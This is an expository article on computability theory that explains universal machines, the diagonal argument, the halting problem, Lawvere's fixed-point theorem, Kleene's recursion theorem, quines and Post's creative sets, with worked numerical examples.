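# Why a universal machine cannot answer every question about its own verdicts

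## Registers, verdicts and what "universal" means

Computability theory is the branch of mathematical logic that studies which questions a mechanical procedure can settle. It took shape in the 1930s, before electronic computers existed, and much of it goes back to the British mathematician Alan Turing. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) described an idealised computing machine and argued that such machines can carry out any calculation a person could do by rule. He showed that one of them, the universal machine, can do the work of all the others. He also showed that, for some precisely stated questions about these machines, no such machine gives the correct answer in every case.

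A universal machine can run any program, including itself, and pass on the result, but it cannot report on everything that programs do. Much of the reason lies in the difference between running a program and answering a question about it. The same difference matters for an agent that tries to work out what it will decide, since the agent is in something like the position of a program working on its own description.

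### Three outcomes

A register is a program that takes a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) and halts with the answer yes, halts with the answer no, or runs forever. It *affirms* a number if it answers yes, *denies* it if it answers no, and is *stumped* on it if it runs forever. A *total* register halts on every number, while a *partial* register may fail to halt on some.

*Turing Computability*, a chapter of the online textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, contains a machine small enough to follow by hand. It works on an unbounded strip of tape made up of cells, and each cell either is blank or holds a single stroke. A number n appears on the tape as a row of n strokes. At each step the machine reads one cell, leaves a stroke or a blank in it, moves to a neighbouring cell, and goes into one of a finite number of internal states. A table fixes all of this in advance:

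| State | On reading a stroke | On reading a blank |
|---|---|---|
| A | erase it, move right, go to B | write a stroke, move right, halt |
| B | erase it, move right, go to A | write a stroke, move right, go to A |

The machine starts in state A at the left end of the row and erases the strokes one at a time, switching between A and B as it goes. If the number is even, it reaches the first blank in state A, writes one stroke and halts. If the number is odd, it reaches the blank in state B, writes a stroke, switches to A, writes another and halts. We read a single stroke on the final tape as yes and anything else as no. The machine is then a total register, P, that affirms the even numbers and denies the odd ones.

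We now change one entry so that when the machine reads a blank in state B, it leaves the cell blank, moves right and stays in B. The results for even numbers stay the same, because on those inputs the machine never reads a blank in state B. On an odd number, it now keeps moving right along empty tape and never halts. This altered register, L, affirms every even number, denies nothing and is stumped on every odd number. L is still *sound* for the question "Is this number even?", meaning that it never gives a false answer, though it may give none.

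Running forever cannot serve as a third signal meaning "don't know", because a signal has to arrive after finitely many steps. Yes and no both do, so anyone patient enough will see them. But if L has run on 3 for a thousand steps without halting, an observer cannot tell it apart from a register that will affirm 3 at step 1,001. Waiting longer does not help, because for any number of steps there is a register that idles for exactly that long and then affirms. The observer can therefore never conclude from waiting alone that L will run forever.

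We can still prove that L never halts on 3 by reading its table and noticing that it will never leave state B. This proof comes from outside L, which outputs nothing. A proof for one register does not by itself give us a method that works for all of them.

The word "stumped" comes from the puzzle literature. Chapter XI of *The Gödelian Puzzle Book* (Smullyan, 2013), a collection of recreational puzzles about Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, is called "How to Stump a Decision Machine". It comes soon after chapters on self-reference and on fixed points (values that an operation leaves unchanged). Textbooks usually call the same three outcomes accepting, rejecting and looping.

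A register here is a whole program, although engineers use the word for a small storage cell in a processor, and some textbooks describe "register machines" built from such cells. The "decision" in "decision machine" is a yes-or-no answer to a mathematical question. The publisher's description of Smullyan's book refers to "decision theory, better known as recursion theory". Recursion theory is an older name for computability theory, whereas philosophers and economists use "decision theory" to mean the theory of rational choice.

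### One list for all registers

A register's table is a finite piece of text, so it is easy to turn into a number. Turing did this with seven signs. He wrote a state as D followed by a run of As, and a symbol as D followed by a run of Cs, with a bare D for the blank. L, R and N stand for a move left, a move right and no move, and a semicolon ends each instruction. His first example is a machine with four states that prints 0 and 1 alternately. Its first instruction, "in state 1, on a blank, print 0, move right, go to state 2", becomes DADDCRDAA. He then replaced A, C, D, L, R, N and the semicolon with the digits 1 to 7, in that order. This turns the first instruction, with its semicolon, into 3133253117, and the whole table into a 47-digit number. Turing called this a description number of the machine, and anyone who has it can recover the table.

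Adding a useless instruction to a table changes its number without changing what the machine does, so a single behaviour has many numbers. But each number describes at most one table, and a simple check of its form shows whether it describes one. We can therefore list every register as R0, R1, R2 and so on by going through the natural numbers in order and keeping those that describe a table. A register's position in this list is its *index*.

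The list contains partial registers like L alongside total ones like P, since the check concerns only the form of a table and not what happens when the machine runs. (Readers who turn to Turing's paper will find the opposite convention about halting. His machines print endless sequences of 0s and 1s, and the defective ones, which he called circular, are those that print only finitely many.)

The choice of Turing's machines also matters little, and a list of all programs in a modern programming language would serve just as well. Turing contended that his machines' operations include all those that anyone uses in computing a number, and he outlined a proof that his notion agrees with a very different definition by the American logician Alonzo Church. The other general definitions of computation that logicians have since proposed pick out the same functions.

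A register takes one number, but a report on a register requires two: the index i and the number x on which to try it. A *pairing code* packs two numbers into one. The usual formula, which goes back to Georg Cantor, gives the pair (a, b) the code

(a + b)(a + b + 1)/2 + b.

The code of (2, 1) is 3 × 4/2 + 1 = 7. The code of (1, 2) is 8, so the order matters. The formula sorts pairs by their sum. One pair has sum 0, two have sum 1 and three have sum 2, so 1 + 2 + ... + s = s(s + 1)/2 pairs have a sum smaller than s. The pairs with sum s therefore begin at the code s(s + 1)/2, which belongs to (s, 0), and among these pairs the code rises by 1 each time b does. Every pair gets a code, and every natural number is the code of exactly one pair.

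Decoding is also mechanical. To decode 7, we find the largest s for which s(s + 1)/2 is at most 7. This is s = 3, because 3 gives 6 and 4 gives 10. Then b = 7 − 6 = 1 and a = 3 − 1 = 2.

### The universal register

A *universal register*, U, takes the code of a pair (i, x) and affirms it if register i affirms x, denies it if register i denies x, and is stumped if register i is stumped on x. Suppose P has index 2 and L has index 5. Then U denies 7, the code of (2, 1), because P denies 1. It affirms 15, the code of (5, 0), because L affirms 0. It runs forever on 22, the code of (5, 1), because L runs forever on 1.

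Such a register exists because following a table is itself a mechanical task. Interpreters, for example, are programs that read other programs and carry out their instructions. Turing imagined a machine that writes out, stage by stage, everything another machine does, looking up the other machine's rules in a copy held inside itself. If we think of those rules as "capable of being taken out and exchanged for others", he wrote, we have something very close to the universal machine.

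*Turing Computability* gives a construction in enough detail to build. The universal machine's tape has three areas. The left area holds the table of the machine to be imitated, M, with five items for each instruction: the current state, the symbol read, the symbol to write, the direction of movement and the next state. The right area holds a copy of M's tape, spread out so that every other cell is free for a marker showing where M is reading. A work area in between holds M's current state. To imitate one step of M, the universal machine does the following:

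1. It finds the marker and reads the symbol beside it.
2. It writes that symbol in the work area, next to M's current state.
3. It searches M's table for the instruction that begins with this state and this symbol.
4. It picks up from the instruction the symbol to write and the direction to move.
5. It copies the new state into the work area, changes the cell on M's tape and shifts the marker.

Then it begins again. If the search in step 3 finds no instruction, M has halted, and the universal machine erases everything except M's tape and halts as well. So if M leaves a single stroke, the universal machine does too, and their verdicts agree. To get U itself, we add a preliminary stage that, in finitely many steps, decodes the pair, goes through the list to the table of register i, and writes x as a row of strokes.

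U must be partial. Its cycle of five steps ends only when M halts, so U runs for as long as register i does. A better design would not change this, because any register that reproduces verdicts faithfully must give none where register i gives none, and L shows that such cases exist. A machine that halted on 22 with a yes or a no would report a verdict for L that L never gave.

U is on the list too. It has a table like any other register, so it has an index, u, and can run on codes that contain u. Given the code of (u, 7), it imitates itself imitating P on 1 and, after a long while, denies. This kind of self-application is harmless. Constructing a number on which U fails because of how the number refers back to U takes one more ingredient, which the diagonal argument supplies.

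### Two questions about the same run

"What does L answer on 3?" is a *verdict question*, so it can only be answered with L's yes or L's no. L gives neither on 3, so the question has no answer. The reply "nothing" is true, but it is a remark about L, not a verdict that L gave.

"Does L affirm 3, yes or no?" is an *affirmation question*, and its true answer is no. A register affirms a number if it halts with yes at some step. Such a step either exists or doesn't, whether or not anyone can find out, so an affirmation question always has a true answer. The answer is no both when the register denies the number and when it runs forever on it. Only a partial register can run forever, so for a total register like P, "does not affirm" is equivalent to "denies".

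| Register i on x | Verdict question | Affirmation question | U on the code of (i, x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| halts with yes | yes | yes | affirms |
| halts with no | no | no | denies |
| runs forever | no answer | no | runs forever |

U handles verdict questions completely, since it delivers a verdict wherever there is one. On affirmation questions it is sound: when U affirms, register i affirms x, and when U denies, register i denies x and so does not affirm it. But U leaves some affirmation questions unanswered. For example, register 5 gives no verdict on 3, so the true answer to "Does register 5 affirm 3?" is no, but U never gives that answer when run on 39, the code of (5, 3).

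L affirms exactly the even numbers, so a register that checks whether x is even answers every affirmation question about L. P already does this. U's failure to answer on 39 therefore does not settle whether some other register could answer the affirmation question for every i and every x. Such a register could analyze tables, whereas U can only run them.

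## The diagonal argument: a number that stumps the universal register

U never halts on 22, the code of (5, 1), because L never halts on 1. The register P gives every verdict that L gives and also denies the odd numbers, so it does halt on 1. The diagonal argument uses U to construct a register for which any other register that gives all the same verdicts also fails to halt on some number.

### The diagonal register

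The new register, D, takes a number x and works in three stages:

1. It computes the code of the pair (x, x).
2. It runs U on that code, which yields register x's verdict on x if there is one.
3. If the verdict is yes, it halts with no. If the verdict is no, it halts with yes.

The pairing formula gives (x, x) the code 2x(2x + 1)/2 + x, which simplifies to 2x(x + 1), so stage 1 is ordinary arithmetic. Stage 2 is U, and stage 3 swaps two outputs. We can join the three tables into one, so D is a register like any other. If U never halts, D stays in stage 2 forever.

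So D affirms x exactly when register x denies x, and denies x exactly when register x affirms x. If register x is stumped on x, so is D.

The list contains every register, so D has an index, d. When D runs on d, it affirms d exactly if register d denies d. But register d is D, so D affirms d exactly if D denies d. A run gives at most one answer, so D cannot do both. It therefore does neither and runs forever on d. U must reproduce that outcome when it runs on the code of (d, d), which is 2d(d + 1), so that number stumps U.

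To try this with small numbers, suppose that D has index 7. (Its real index would be enormous, because D's table contains the whole of U's.) The number that stumps U is then 2 × 7 × 8 = 112. P still has index 2 and L has index 5, and we add a register Q, with index 4, that denies every number. This is what the four registers do with one another's indices, with a dash where a register runs forever:

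| Register | on 2 | on 4 | on 5 | on 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2 (P) | **yes** | yes | no | no |
| R4 (Q) | no | **no** | no | no |
| R5 (L) | yes | yes | **–** | – |
| R7 (D) | no | yes | – | **–** |

The bold entries form the diagonal, where each register is given its own index. D's row is the diagonal with yes and no swapped. D is silent on 5 only because L is. D's row crosses the diagonal in the last column, so the entry there has to be the reverse of itself, which neither yes nor no can be.

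When U runs on 112, it decodes the number. Since 14 × 15/2 = 105 and 112 − 105 = 7, the pair is (7, 7). U finds D's table and begins to imitate D on 7. The imitated D computes 2 × 7 × 8 = 112 and starts its own copy of U on 112. That copy decodes 112, finds D's table, begins to imitate D on 7, and so on without end. Each level needs a verdict from the level inside it, so no level ever returns one.

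We can also see this by counting steps. If D halted on 7 after n steps, D would have to imitate all n of those steps during that same run, as well as compute the code and reverse the verdict. The run would then take more than n steps, which is impossible.

The run also never repeats itself, because the tape has to hold more and more nested copies. This matters because a machine that watches another can detect a repeating loop when it occurs. Hamkins and Nenu (2024) point out in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* that the difficulty lies with runs that go on forever without repeating.

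Infinitely many numbers stump U in the same way as 112. Each useless instruction we add to D's table gives a register with the same behaviour but a different index, and the argument applies to that index too.

No register can supply D's missing verdicts the way P supplies L's. Suppose that a total register T agrees with D wherever D gives a verdict, and let t be T's index. Because T is total, it halts on t, so D halts on t with the opposite verdict. But T agrees with D there, so T's verdict on t would have to be its own opposite, which is impossible. Hence no such T exists.

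### What the proof takes for granted

The proof has five premises. Each of them fails in some conceivable system, and the conclusion then no longer follows.

1. No register both affirms and denies a number. Suppose instead that a machine could print yes, keep working and later print no. D could then do both on its own index and U could report both, so nothing would force either of them into silence. The price is that a yes would no longer rule out a no.

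2. U reports faithfully. A reporter that gives up on every imitation after a million steps, and then denies, would halt on every number. But build D from this reporter and run it on its own index. The imitation uses up its million steps, the reporter denies, and D affirms. The reporter has then given a false verdict on D.

3. A register can reverse a verdict. Imagine a list on which the only register is one that affirms every number. Nothing on this list turns a yes into a no. The one register is universal for the list, since yes is always the correct report, and no number stumps it.

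4. A register can take its own index as input. If registers came in levels, and each accepted only the indices of registers on lower levels, then nobody could run D on d. A register could report on everything below it, but none could report on the whole list with itself included.

5. D is on the list. Some shorter lists contain only total registers and have a reporter that always halts. A D built from that reporter always halts too, so it cannot be on the list, because it would have to give a verdict on its own index and no verdict fits. Programming languages in which every program halts are in this position. Higuchi (2025), in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem*, states the general result: no total computable reporter covers every total yes-or-no register. Adding the missing D to the list does not help, since the longer list has a new diagonal.

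The full list of registers satisfies all five because it includes partial registers, so D can be on the list and still give no verdict on d.

### Why no contradiction follows

"D affirms d exactly if D denies d" would be a contradiction if every run had to end in yes or no, because reversal swaps those two answers. But a run can also produce no answer. When U produces nothing, D has nothing to reverse, so it produces nothing either. Silence is therefore the one fixed point of reversal, the only outcome that reversal leaves unchanged, and it is the outcome of running D on d.

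We would get a contradiction only if we also assumed that U always halts. Yanofsky (2003), in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*, interprets many arguments this way, including Cantor's, Gödel's and Turing's. On this view, the apparent paradoxes are really limits, and a system that violates one becomes inconsistent.

No sound register can answer every affirmation question, even if it analyzes tables instead of only running them as U does. Let V be any register that is sound for these questions. Let W be the register that, given x, runs V on the code of (x, x) and reverses the answer, and let w be its index. If V affirmed the code of (w, w), W would deny w, and if V denied the code, W would affirm w. Either answer from V would be false, so V, being sound, gives none. W therefore runs forever on w, and the true answer to "Does register w affirm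 w?" is no.

So every sound register misses at least one affirmation question, and we can say which one and what the right answer is. We could add a line to V's table that makes it deny this one code. The improved V is still sound, but the register that reverses its answers has a different table from W, so the improved V misses a new question. The difficulty is to be right about every case, since any single case is trivial to decide, as *Turing Computability* notes. For instance, a register that denies everything is right about (w, w).

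Textbooks usually make the point with the *halting problem*, which is to decide whether a given program halts on a given input. In the standard proof, which Hamkins and Nenu set out, we suppose that some procedure always decides this correctly. We then write a program q that takes a program p and uses the procedure to find out whether p would halt when given itself as input. If p would halt, q loops forever; otherwise, q halts at once. When we run q on itself, it halts if and only if it does not halt. Running forever doesn't avoid the contradiction here, because it is one of the two outcomes that q swaps. So no such procedure exists.

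### The general form

The American mathematician William Lawvere published a general version of the diagonal argument in 1969. A simple case involves a table whose rows and columns have the same labels, with an entry in every cell. A *pattern* is any choice of one entry for each column. In this case, Lawvere's theorem is that if every pattern occurs as a row, then every operation on entries has a fixed point.

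Suppose we apply any operation to each entry on the diagonal. The results form a pattern, so they occur as some row, a. Row a's entry in column a is therefore the result of applying the operation to the diagonal entry in that column. But that diagonal entry is the same entry of row a, so the operation leaves it unchanged.

The theorem also implies that if some operation changes every entry, then some pattern is missing from the rows. When the only entries are yes and no, swapping them is such an operation, and the missing pattern is the diagonal with every answer swapped. Cantor used this argument to prove that no list contains every set of natural numbers.

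Lawvere stated the theorem for a broad class of mathematical structures, but the argument uses few of their properties. According to *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* (2010), being able to form pairs is enough, and even weaker conditions suffice. The condition that every pattern occurs is harder to meet. Higuchi shows that if we count every conceivable pattern, a table meets this condition only when there is a single possible entry, because with two or more, some operation changes every entry. The theorem is more useful when only some patterns and operations count.

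In the table for registers, each row is the behaviour of a register, and each entry is yes, no or silence. The relevant operations are those a register can carry out on the outcome of another register's run. Because U exists, we can build a register that applies any such operation to each diagonal entry. The result is therefore a row of the table, so the operation has a fixed point. For reversal, the fixed point is silence. An operation that turns yes into no, and both no and silence into yes, has no fixed point, so no register can carry it out. A register that answered every affirmation question would make this operation easy to carry out, which gives another proof that no such register exists.

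Higuchi also describes a system that has every row it needs because it lacks reversal. Its objects are sets of natural numbers, and each serves as both data and a program. Every number in a program encodes an instruction of the form "output n once the input contains all the numbers in u", where u is a finite set. To encode an instruction, we add up 2^i for each i in u and pair the total with n using the earlier pairing formula.

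The number 14 is the code of (0, 4), so it means "always output 4". For u = {1, 2} the total is 2 + 4 = 6, and the code of (6, 7) is 98, so 98 means "output 7 once the input contains 1 and 2". The program {14, 98} outputs 4 and 7 when we run it on {1, 2}. When we run it on itself it outputs only 4, because neither 1 nor 2 belongs to {14, 98}.

Adding numbers to the input of such a program never removes anything from the output. No such program can therefore output exactly the numbers missing from its input, which is the operation that would serve as reversal. Every operation these programs can perform occurs as a row and so has a fixed point. For example, adding 1 to every number in a set and then including 0 leaves the set of all natural numbers unchanged.

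### Turing's machine and its own number

Turing met the same obstacle in 1936. He called a machine circle-free if it goes on printing 0s and 1s without end. He began with a tempting but faulty argument that nobody can list the computable sequences, which are the sequences that circle-free machines print. Given such a list, we could form a new sequence whose nth figure is 1 minus the nth figure of the nth sequence. If the new sequence were the Kth on the list, its Kth figure, f, would satisfy f = 1 − f. Then 1 = 2f, so 1 would be even, which is impossible.

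Turing located the mistake in the assumption that a machine can compute the reversed diagonal, the assumption that puts this sequence on the list. Such a machine would have to tell circle-free machines from all others, and there is no general process for this.

Turing still had to prove that no such process exists. The most direct way is to assume that one does and derive the contradiction above. He thought this proof perfectly sound, but feared it might leave readers with a feeling that "there must be something wrong". So he used the diagonal sequence without swapping its 0s and 1s.

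Suppose a tester could always decide correctly whether a number describes a circle-free machine. Turing combined this tester with the universal machine to make a machine H, which goes through the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. If a number fails the test, H moves to the next. If it passes, H adds one to a running count, R, of the numbers that have passed. H then imitates the machine with that number until it has the first R figures of that machine's sequence, and prints the Rth. The tester always reaches a decision and a circle-free machine always produces its next figure, so each of these tasks ends and H is circle-free.

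H eventually reaches its own description number, K, which the tester has to pass because H is circle-free. If four numbers have passed before K, R is now 5, and as Turing pointed out, the instruction for this step amounts to working out the first five figures of H's own sequence and copying down the fifth. H can work out the first four. But the fifth is the figure H is about to print, so to find it H has to imitate itself up to this point, where the imitation has the same task. H never finds the fifth figure, so it prints only four and is not circle-free. Since H would have to be both circle-free and not circle-free, the tester cannot exist.

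H at K is in the same position as U at 112, running one imitation inside another without ever reaching a verdict. The conclusions differ because Turing had assumed a tester that guarantees that H never gets stuck. We made no such assumption about U, so we can conclude only that U runs forever.

Many authors credit Turing's paper with the halting problem, but Hamkins and Nenu found that neither the problem nor the word "halt" appears in it. Turing proved that no machine can decide in general whether a given machine is circle-free. That question is strictly harder than the halting problem, so proving it undecidable is a weaker result. Turing came closer with his next result, that no machine can tell in general whether a given machine ever prints a 0. This is nearly the halting problem, since we can make a machine print a special symbol just before it halts. The logician Stephen Kleene gave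 the familiar self-referential argument in a 1952 textbook, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit, because he supplied the ideas that the result needs.

H is unusual because it reverses nothing. Floyd (2012), in *Turing and Wittgenstein*, stresses that it is not a contrary machine and describes the command that defeats it as "do what you do". The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who had received a copy of Turing's paper in 1937, put the point in terms of rules in 1947. Suppose we have a list of rules for writing out decimals, and a diagonal rule that takes its nth place from the nth rule. If the diagonal rule were the hundredth on the list, it would require only that its hundredth place equal itself. Wittgenstein wrote that the instruction there becomes "Do the same as you are doing", which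 nobody can follow. On Floyd's reading, this is a genuine proof that the diagonal rule differs from every rule on the list, and it needs neither negation nor a contradiction.

Let C be D without the reversal, so that C runs U on the code of (x, x) and returns the verdict unchanged. On its own index, C runs forever, by the same step-counting argument as before. This results from how C is built, not from its task. C's task is to give the same verdict on x as register x does, and on its own index either yes or no would meet that requirement. Another register could do all of C's task and answer yes on its own index if its table had a special line for that number. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can contain such a line about itself. A special line would not help D, because whichever answer it gave on d, the register would no longer be giving the opposite of register d's verdict.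 Any register that does D's task, however we write its table, must therefore give no verdict on its own index.

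## The recursion theorem: programs that use their own number

The *recursion theorem*, which Stephen Kleene published in 1938, shows how a program can compute its own index while it runs. A table can therefore have a special line for its own index without storing the number. If the line did store the number, adding it would change the index, which depends on the whole table, and correcting the number would change the index again.

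The theorem is about programs that output numbers, so we now also read the tables on our list as programs of this kind. A program's output is the number of strokes on the tape when it halts. An output of 1 still counts as a yes and any other output as a no, so program i and register i have the same table. A function is *computable* if some program outputs the function's value on every input where it has one and runs forever on all other inputs. A function is *total* if it has a value for every number. A function of two numbers takes the code of the pair as its input.

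### Writing an input into a program

Suppose program a expects the code of a pair (y, x). We can fix y in advance by adding instructions at the front of its table that take x, form the code of (y, x) and pass it on to the rest. The result is a program that needs only x. We write S(a, y) for its index, so that for all a, y and x:

program S(a, y) on x does the same as program a on the code of (y, x).

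For example, U has index u, so program S(u, 5) takes x and runs U on the code of (5, x). Since L has index 5, this program gives the same verdicts as L.

The *s-m-n theorem*, also Kleene's, states that S is a total computable function. Its name comes from the general version, which fixes m inputs and leaves n open. The theorem holds because editing a table and finding the new table's place on the list are both mechanical tasks that always end. Neither involves running program a, so S(a, y) exists even if program a never halts.

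### The two forms and their proofs

The first form of the recursion theorem is:

*For every total computable function f, there is a number e such that programs e and f(e) behave alike.*

The second form is:

*For every computable function g(e, x), total or partial, there is a number e such that program e on x computes g(e, x).*

Two programs behave alike if they give the same output on the same inputs and run forever on the same inputs. In the first form, we can think of f as a mechanical procedure for turning programs into other programs. By the theorem, no such procedure changes the behaviour of every program. The numbers e and f(e) need not be equal. For example, if f(e) = e + 1 for every e, they always differ, but two neighbouring programs somewhere on our list must still behave alike. If f instead adds a step to the end of every table that swaps yes and no, then some register behaves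 the same as its reversed version. That register gives no verdict on any number, because the swap would change any yes or no it gave.

The proof of the first form takes six lines:

1. For each x, let s(x) be the index of this program: "Given y, run program x on x. If that halts with output n, run program n on y." By the s-m-n theorem, s is total and computable.
2. Since f and s are both total and computable, some program computes f(s(x)) from x. Let v be its index.
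3. Let e = s(v).
4. By line 1, program e, given y, first runs program v on v and then runs the program whose index comes out.
5. By line 2, program v on v halts with output f(s(v)), which is f(e).
6. So program e, given y, does whatever program f(e) does on y.

Line 1 is the diagonal step, since it runs program x on its own index. That run may never end, but s(x) still exists, because computing s(x) only means writing the program down. If program x never halts on x, s(x) is the index of a program that never halts on any input.

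To get the second form, take any computable g(e, x) and let a be the index of a program that computes it from the code of (e, x). Then S(a, e) is the index of a program that computes g(e, x) from x alone. Let f(e) = S(a, e). The function f is total even if g is not, so the first form gives an e for which program e behaves like program f(e). Program e therefore computes g(e, x) on input x.

The reverse derivation is just as short. Given f, let g(e, x) be the result of running program f(e) on x. Fenner (2024), in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation*, proves each form from the other in this way. Kleene proved the second form, and Hartley Rogers proved the first some years later. Fenner remarks that some authors confuse the two.

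*Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem* (Moschovakis, 2010) also gives a direct, one-line proof of the second form. Let a be the index of a program that, given the code of (t, x), computes g(S(t, t), x). Let e = S(a, a). Program e on x does what program a does on the code of (a, x), so it computes g(S(a, a), x), which is g(e, x). Kleene's original proof was the last two lines of a section in a short paper about notation for infinite ordinal numbers. When students asked how he had found it, he replied, perhaps jokingly, that he had just fiddled with the s-m-n property.

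Both proofs are also recipes. From an index for g we can compute a, and from a we can compute e.

### Programs that print themselves

The simplest use of the second form sets g(e, x) = e. The theorem then gives a program that ignores its input and outputs its own index, from which anyone can recover its table.

It may seem that no program could do this. To print a text, a program can store the text and copy it out, but a program is always longer than any text stored inside it. Sipser, in *Recursion Theorem and Logic*, compares the problem to a factory that makes factories, which would seem to need plans for a whole factory plus all the equipment for building one. The solution is to store only part of the program and use that part twice. Sipser shows that this works even in English, with an instruction much like this one:

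Copy out the following, then copy it again inside quotation marks: "Copy out the following, then copy it again inside quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction writes down the whole instruction, quotation included. No part of it refers to the whole, because "the following" refers only to the quotation. The same method gives a one-line program in the language Python:

`c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)`

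The first half stores some text under the name c. The second half prints this text, replacing %r with c itself in quotation marks. The doubled percent sign prints as a single one. The output is exactly the line above.

Programmers call such a program a *quine*. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, describe it as having a data part and an instruction part, and point out that John von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine in the late 1940s has the same structure. Von Neumann's machine carries a tape that describes everything in the machine except the tape. The machine follows this description to build a new machine, copies the description, and attaches the copy to the new machine. In the direct proof, S(a, a) works the same way. It is program a with the number a written into it, so it contains both the instructions and a description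 of them.

A recent application comes from computer security, where two servers may each need to check that the other is running the right program, A or B, before they exchange confidential data. Each server can compare the other program's digest, a short fingerprint computed from the program's text, with the digest it expects. But writing A's digest into B changes B's digest, and writing B's new digest into A changes A's digest, and so on without end. Imamura (2026), in *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem*, solves the problem with a version of the theorem for several programs at once, which goes back to Raymond Smullyan. Imamura's tool takes programs with blanks where one another's texts should go, and turns them into Python files that can each reconstruct the exact text of all the others. Each server then computes the other program's expected digest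 from that text.

### The contrarian

Let V again be any register that is sound for affirmation questions. We can think of V as a predictor that is never wrong about other registers but may give no answer.

For g(e, x), we take the outcome of running V on the code of (e, x) and reversing the verdict. The second form then gives a register Z, with index z, that does the following on any number x:

1. It computes its own index, z.
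2. It runs V on the code of (z, x).
3. If V affirms, it denies x. If V denies, it affirms x.

Z is a *contrarian*, a program that consults a prediction of its own answer and does the opposite. Fenner and Sipser both use such a program in a short proof that no machine can correctly decide, for every machine and input, whether the machine accepts the input. Sipser compares the predictor to someone with a crystal ball who says you will say hello within five minutes, a prediction you can prove wrong by keeping quiet.

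There are three possible cases:

| V on the code of (z, x) | Z on x | Does register z affirm x? | V's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| affirms | denies | no | false |
| denies | affirms | yes | false |
| runs forever | runs forever | no | none |

Since V is sound, only the last row is possible. V is stumped on the code of (z, x), so Z is stumped on x. The true answer to "Does register z affirm x?" is no, but V cannot give it.

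Without soundness, we know only that V is either silent or wrong. For example, the register Q from the earlier table denies every number, so as a predictor it always answers that the register in question does not affirm. Q's contrarian therefore affirms every number, so Q is wrong about it. A contrarian's construction is not enough to show that it never affirms; we also need to know that its predictor is sound.

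We also cannot repair V by building this conclusion into its table. The second form lets a register compute its own index, and from that the index of its own contrarian. So we could write a register that behaves like V except that it answers no to any question about its own contrarian. That contrarian would run the new register, get a no, and affirm, so the no would be false and the new register would be unsound. The argument "V is sound, so its contrarian never affirms" is correct about V, but its premise is false for a register that uses the argument to answer questions about its own contrarian.

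We built the diagonal register D from U, but we can build a contrarian for any predictor. The construction is also uniform. Let c(i) be the index of the contrarian that consults register i. The function c is total and computable because the proof of the recursion theorem gives a procedure for finding this index. Given a predictor with index i, we can therefore compute a question on which it fails, such as the code of (c(i), 0), without knowing how the predictor works or whether it is sound.

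The register W, which ran V on the code of (x, x), already defeated any sound V in a similar way. But W was certain to get stuck only when its input was its own index. Z computes its own index on every input, so V fails on the code of (z, n) for every n.

A program can use its own index for purposes other than reversing a verdict. Call a program minimal if no shorter program behaves the same way. Fenner and Sipser show that no machine can list infinitely many minimal programs and nothing else. Suppose such a machine exists. We write a program that computes its own text, measures its length, and runs the machine until a program longer than itself appears on the list. It then imitates that longer program on its input. Our program is shorter and behaves the same way, so the listed program is not minimal, which contradicts our assumption about the machine.

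### Patching the predictor

As with W, we can add the right answer about Z to V, and the patched register is still sound. Let V0 be the original predictor and z0 the index of its contrarian. The patched predictor, V1, denies the code of (z0, x) for every x and otherwise does what V0 does. The patch doesn't change register z0, which consults V0 and not V1.

But V1 has its own contrarian, with index z1 = c(v1), where v1 is the index of V1. By the same argument, V1 gives no answer on the code of (z1, x) for any x. We can patch this too and get V2, whose contrarian has index z2, and so on.

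The numbers z0, z1, z2, ... are all different, because each predictor answers "no" to the questions about all the earlier contrarians but never answers those about its own. The original predictor V0 never answers any of these questions. For example, V5 differs from V0 only on questions about the first five contrarians, and V5 never answers those about the sixth, so V0 doesn't either. Every sound predictor therefore fails on infinitely many contrarians, and no finite number of patches deals with all of them.

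Infinitely many patches do not help either. The sequence z0, z1, z2, ... is computable, so a single register can contain all the patches. Given the code of (i, x), this register alternates between running V0 and computing the sequence, and it denies if i appears in the sequence. It is sound if V0 is, and it answers correctly about every contrarian in the sequence. But this register also has an index, so it has a contrarian of its own, which is not in the sequence. We can patch that one too and start a second infinite sequence.

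The American logician Emil Post described this process in a lecture, *Recursively Enumerable Sets of Positive Integers and Their Decision Problems* (1944). He considered any mechanically produced list of true statements of the form "n is not in the set generated by B", where B is a set of rules. He showed how to use the rules that produce the list to compute a true statement of the same form that the list omits. Adding this statement gives a longer list, which also omits a true statement. Post noted that we can continue past any infinite sequence of additions, but that if a mechanical process makes the additions, the resulting list still omits a true statement.

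Post concluded that "mathematical thinking is, and must remain, essentially creative". The theorem supports the weaker claim that no fixed machine produces all the true statements of this kind. Computing the next omission is routine, and a machine can do it. The computation also works on lists that contain false statements, but then the new statement may be false too. Post acknowledged that there is no general method for telling which lists contain only true statements. A person who adds statements to a list has to rely on the original list being sound, just as a machine would, and the proof does not show that people are better at judging whether it is.

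### Creative sets

Post defined a class of sets for which this kind of extension is always possible. A set of numbers is *enumerable* (usually called "recursively enumerable") if some register affirms all of its members and no other numbers. A set is *productive* if there is a total computable function p such that, whenever register i affirms only members of the set, p(i) is a member that register i does not affirm. A set is *creative* if it is enumerable and the numbers outside it form a productive set.

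Let A be the set of every x such that register x affirms x. A is enumerable, because a register can run U on the code of (x, x) and return the verdict. A is also creative, with p(i) = i. Suppose that register i affirms only numbers outside A. If it affirmed i, then i would belong to A by definition, contrary to the assumption. So register i does not affirm i, which also means that i is outside A.

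Post's main example was the set of true statements of the form "n is in the set generated by B". In our terms, this is the set of codes that U affirms, which are the affirmation questions whose true answer is yes. Here the contrarian supplies the function p. Suppose register i affirms only codes outside this set. We turn it into a predictor that denies whatever register i affirms and is silent on everything else. This predictor is sound, so if its contrarian has index z, the code of (z, 0) is outside the set and register i does not affirm it.

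Creative sets are as hard to decide as any enumerable set can be. Post showed that a method for deciding the set of codes that U affirms could be used to decide every enumerable set, and John Myhill proved in 1955 that the same is true of every creative set. Moschovakis describes Myhill's proof as perhaps the first important published application of the recursion theorem by anyone other than Kleene.

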